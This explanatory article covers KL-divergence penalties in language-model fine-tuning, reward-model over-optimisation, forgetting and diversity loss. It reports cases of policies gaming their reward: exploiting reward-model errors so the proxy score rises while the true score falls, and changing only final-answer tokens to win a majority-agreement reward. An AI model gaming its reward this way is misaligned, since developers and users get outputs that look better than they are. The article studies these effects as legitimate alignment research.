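A policy's divergence from the reference model limits how much it can exploit the reward model's errors. If those errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s over the reference model's own responses, a policy K nats from the reference model can raise the average error by at most s√(2K). When s is 0.5, the limit is 1.0 at 2 nats and 2.0 at 8 nats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove the same bound for the true reward in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, so a tight limit on divergence restricts real improvement as well as exploitation.

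### How β acts in each family

PPO measures the penalty on responses from the current policy, so the penalty changes as those responses change. β sets the weight of the penalty but doesn't fix how far the policy moves. In the running example, the optimal policy is 0.11 nats from the reference model at β = 1, 0.47 at β = 0.5 and 1.61 at β = 0.1, and these figures would differ with a different success rate. Lambert notes that with the adaptive β described earlier, runs with different random seeds end at the same KL, which makes them easier to compare.

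In basic DPO, β only scales the margins between fixed pairs of responses, and training never measures the text that the policy produces. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting KL divergence from the reference model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss drops to zero once a pair's margin reaches 1. They ran each method at seven values of β. A smaller β generally led to a larger divergence, but the same β gave different divergences across model sizes and methods. The smallest model moved much further than the larger ones, and IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO. The divergence also kept growing during a single pass through the data.

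Guided decoding applies β at every token. The decoder has both models' probabilities at each step, so a developer can calculate that step's divergence exactly. With exact soft-optimal values, the token log-ratios sum to (r − V)/β over a response with reward r, where V is the value of the prompt. If rewards are 0 or 1 and β is 0.1, the divergence over the whole response is at most about 6.7 nats, however rarely the reference model succeeds.

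Errors in Q do not cancel in this way. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the candidates' values add about 0.02 nats per token at β = 0.1, or 6 nats over 300 tokens. Such errors probably explain why Q♯ reached 7.1 and 8.7 nats on MATH at that β.

### When the true reward starts to fall

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true reward, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

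The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

R_best-of-n(d) = d(a − b·d),

R_RL(d) = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats and is back at its starting score at 16. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at 20 nats and the return to the starting score at 148. The second formula cannot hold close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

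Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then tested its predictions beyond that range, up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. A larger proxy improved the outcome smoothly. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it, but its peak gold score was higher. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. A change that adds little KL can also alter behaviour substantially if it is well targeted.

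"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found the KL penalty less effective than the theory suggests. At a given divergence from the base model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training earlier. The paper notes that this result could depend on its settings, and all its other PPO experiments ran without a penalty.

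DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall as KL grew. They measured it by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse. Only the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, and neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs reliably identified the better models. A developer therefore has to judge generated text during training, even though DPO itself does not require generating any.

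The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports the general pattern more strongly than it supports either formula.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

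√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence allowed. Their model treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The labels cover at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. More divergence than the labels can support brings no further gain. The useful K therefore grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

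In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and √M explained 80.3 per cent. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

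The test used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not trained policies, and again used a model in place of people. The theory also explains why the true reward has a ceiling, but not why it falls with further optimisation. It assumes an ideal proxy that accounts for its own uncertainty, so further optimisation never lowers the true reward, whereas actual reward models can be wrong with high confidence.

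### RL's Razor

A policy can also lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also studied a robot-control model as a fourth case. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning, mostly on correct answers from stronger models, and others with GRPO, using a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached.

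At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost a good deal, especially after training on mathematics. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task. This measure is useful because nobody can test everything a model used to know.

Forward KL, which averages over the original model's text, predicted forgetting better than the reverse KL used in the usual penalty. The researchers compared predictors on a small network that learned to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, and measured forgetting by how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. Forward KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, reverse KL 93 per cent, and measures of change in the weights at most 58 per cent. For the language models, forward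 KL explained 71 per cent.

Further tests changed the training data. The digit task has many correct labellings. Supervised training on the one with the lowest KL caused less forgetting than GRPO did, and supervised training on the answers of a GRPO-trained model matched GRPO's trade-off. The algorithm therefore seems to matter mainly because of the distribution it produces.

On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues also separated the effect of training on a model's own samples from the effect of using wrong answers as negative examples. A version of REINFORCE that trained the model only on its own correct answers did about as well as GRPO. SimPO, trained on pairs from other models, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that offline DPO would cause more forgetting than GRPO when its pairs come from other models, but the study did not test DPO, online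 or offline.

Their explanation is that a policy gradient reweights responses the model already gives. In the running example, the policy that is always right and keeps the original proportions among correct answers is 1.61 nats from the reference model. A policy that always gives one particular correct response, which had a probability of 0.001 under the reference model, is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats away. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions can move a model towards the second kind of policy. The paper includes a theorem that, for rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy closest to the reference model.

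The theorem applies only to reverse KL, not to forward KL, which predicted forgetting best and is infinite for a policy that is always right. It also assumes a mathematical form that neural networks generally lack, and it treats each update as a nearly complete refit to the policy's own correct samples.

### Tests of the forgetting result

Other work supports the finding that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples causes less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same result independently. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept almost all of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning.

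The size of the gap depends on how supervised training is done. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) re-ran experiments from a later paper by Shenfeld and others, and from a separate group. Supervised runs with similar gains on science questions could differ substantially in how much they forgot, and the reported forgetting was hard to reproduce even when settings were chosen only for performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues had already reduced this problem in *RL's Razor* by comparing the best trade-offs from many settings, but their lowest learning rate for supervised training on language tasks was 1e-5, and a lower rate might have caused less forgetting.

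The source of the demonstrations also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on solutions written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma 3 model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own text the solutions presumably resembled. The supervised Qwen3 model even beat the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Evidence for KL as the predictor of forgetting is weaker. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that were learning new facts. A larger KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on biomedical questions it often went with less forgetting of instruction following. Each correlation rests on only six models, so these results cast doubt on a universal relation between KL and forgetting but don't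 refute it.

A possible reason is that KL on the new task does not directly measure change on old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence on an old task's text bounds the loss of reward on that task. The usual KL penalty uses prompts from the current task, so it protects old abilities only if the old and new tasks have similar text. A model trained on chemistry could stay close to its reference model on chemistry prompts and still change its answers about law.

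Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most forgetting to "confident conflicts", tokens in the demonstrations that contradict the model's confident predictions. Excluding these tokens from training nearly eliminated forgetting. This fits the KL account, since learning such a token requires a large change in probability, but it suggests that a few tokens cause most of the forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for the cause in the network's internal circuits, but its reinforcement-learning runs start from the supervised model. They therefore measure the effect of adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, not of using it instead.

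The direction of the KL alone doesn't explain the difference. In simulations, *Retaining by Doing* found that reinforcement learning can forget more than supervised fine-tuning if the initial policy has a single peak, but forgets less if there are separate peaks for old and new behaviour. The KL direction alone would suggest that reinforcement learning forgets more, because it minimises a reverse KL, which can lead the model to concentrate on one kind of response, while supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, which is supposed to make the model cover every kind in its target.

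*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for a distribution with two peaks. Supervised training on data that contains only the new behaviour removes the old one, while a reverse-KL objective preserves the old behaviour if the target distribution includes it. Training can still lose the old behaviour once it becomes so rare that small batches contain no examples of it.

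### Training without a KL penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need for the penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), advocates of removing the penalty also consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that a reverse-KL penalty limits improvement by confining the policy to responses that the reference model already gives. At commonly used strengths, however, the penalty still allows large improvements. With rewards of 0 or 1 and β at 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so even a one-in-a-million solution becomes nearly certain. The practical difficulty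 is that training may never sample such a solution.

Removing the penalty does not always help. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without it for models that take both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning but worse on general benchmarks. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), removing a penalty with a weight of 0.01 made a 3-billion-parameter model worse at spatial tasks, most clearly in three dimensions. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the reward came only at the end. Those models were small and trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that generated the batch, so the result is about the stability of updates rather than distance from a base model.

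A policy trained without a KL penalty can still stay close to the original model. The GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* had no penalty and moved less than supervised fine-tuning did. But nothing limits the drift if training continues. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when PPO had no penalty.

Diversity is at greater risk, because with β at zero a policy that always repeats one correct solution earns the same reward as one that uses many. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that the objective then does nothing to preserve diversity. Policy gradient also tends to favour the correct solution that was more common at the start. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution with probability 0.15, another with 0.05 and a wrong answer with 0.80, and training can adjust each one's score independently. The average update to a correct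 solution's score is proportional to its current probability, so the first solution's score initially rises three times as fast as the second's.

When accuracy reaches 99 per cent, the first solution is about 39 times as common as the second, up from three times at the start. The policy is then about 1.7 nats from the reference model. A policy with the same accuracy and the original 3:1 ratio would be 1.5 nats away. Nearly eliminating the second solution therefore adds only about 0.2 nats to the divergence.

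This loss appears when a model has many attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and training raises one to 100 per cent but lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but with 64 attempts it falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites several studies in which accuracy over many attempts fell below the base model's.

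A reverse-KL penalty counters this drift because the optimal policy under it keeps equally good responses in the same proportions as the base model. In practice, a weak penalty may act too slowly to achieve this. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) adds that reverse KL restricts exploration by keeping the policy close to the base model's most common responses. It presents the choice of divergence as a way to reduce the loss of diversity.

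### Which KL figures are comparable

Published KL figures often differ in what they measure, most importantly in the direction of the divergence. *RL's Razor* reports forward KL on the new task, while Gao and colleagues and the 2024 study of DPO plot reverse KL, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The prompts also matter, because a model tuned on mathematics may diverge strongly from the base model on mathematics prompts but hardly at all in conversation.

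Estimators differ even for the same direction. *UpSkill* (2026) adds up the log-ratios over a response. GRPO commonly uses a different formula for each token, which *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives as

u − log u − 1, with u = π_ref/π.

For a token with a probability of 0.12 under the policy and 0.10 under the reference model, the log-ratio is 0.18 and GRPO's KL formula gives 0.016. The two have the same average over many tokens sampled from the current policy, but generally not over tokens from an older policy.

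Forward and reverse KL also act differently as penalties. Differentiating GRPO's KL formula on sampled tokens, without correcting for how changes to the policy affect the sampling, gives the gradient of the forward KL on average at each position. Training can therefore penalize forward KL even when the reported value is reverse KL.

Length affects total KL and average KL per token in opposite ways, as the earlier example showed. *Don't Peek at the Answer* describes a related problem in training that rewards agreement with the majority answer. The policy can get the reward by changing only the few tokens of the final answer, so the total KL stays low even though the answers have changed completely.

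Changing the sampling temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, so it can create divergence without any training. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, halving the temperature changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. That is a divergence of 0.08 nats from the same model at its normal temperature, or 8 nats over a hundred such tokens.

The safest comparisons therefore come from a single experiment with the same prompts, reference model, temperature and estimator. Such experiments allow comparisons of Q♯ with Controlled Decoding, DPO with IPO, and A*-PO with PPO and GRPO. The reward-KL curves for VAS and PPO on summaries give the clearest comparison between guidance and weight changes. The KL figures for HyPO and DPO on Reddit summaries cannot be compared with those for Q♯ on school mathematics, because the models, tasks and response lengths differ.
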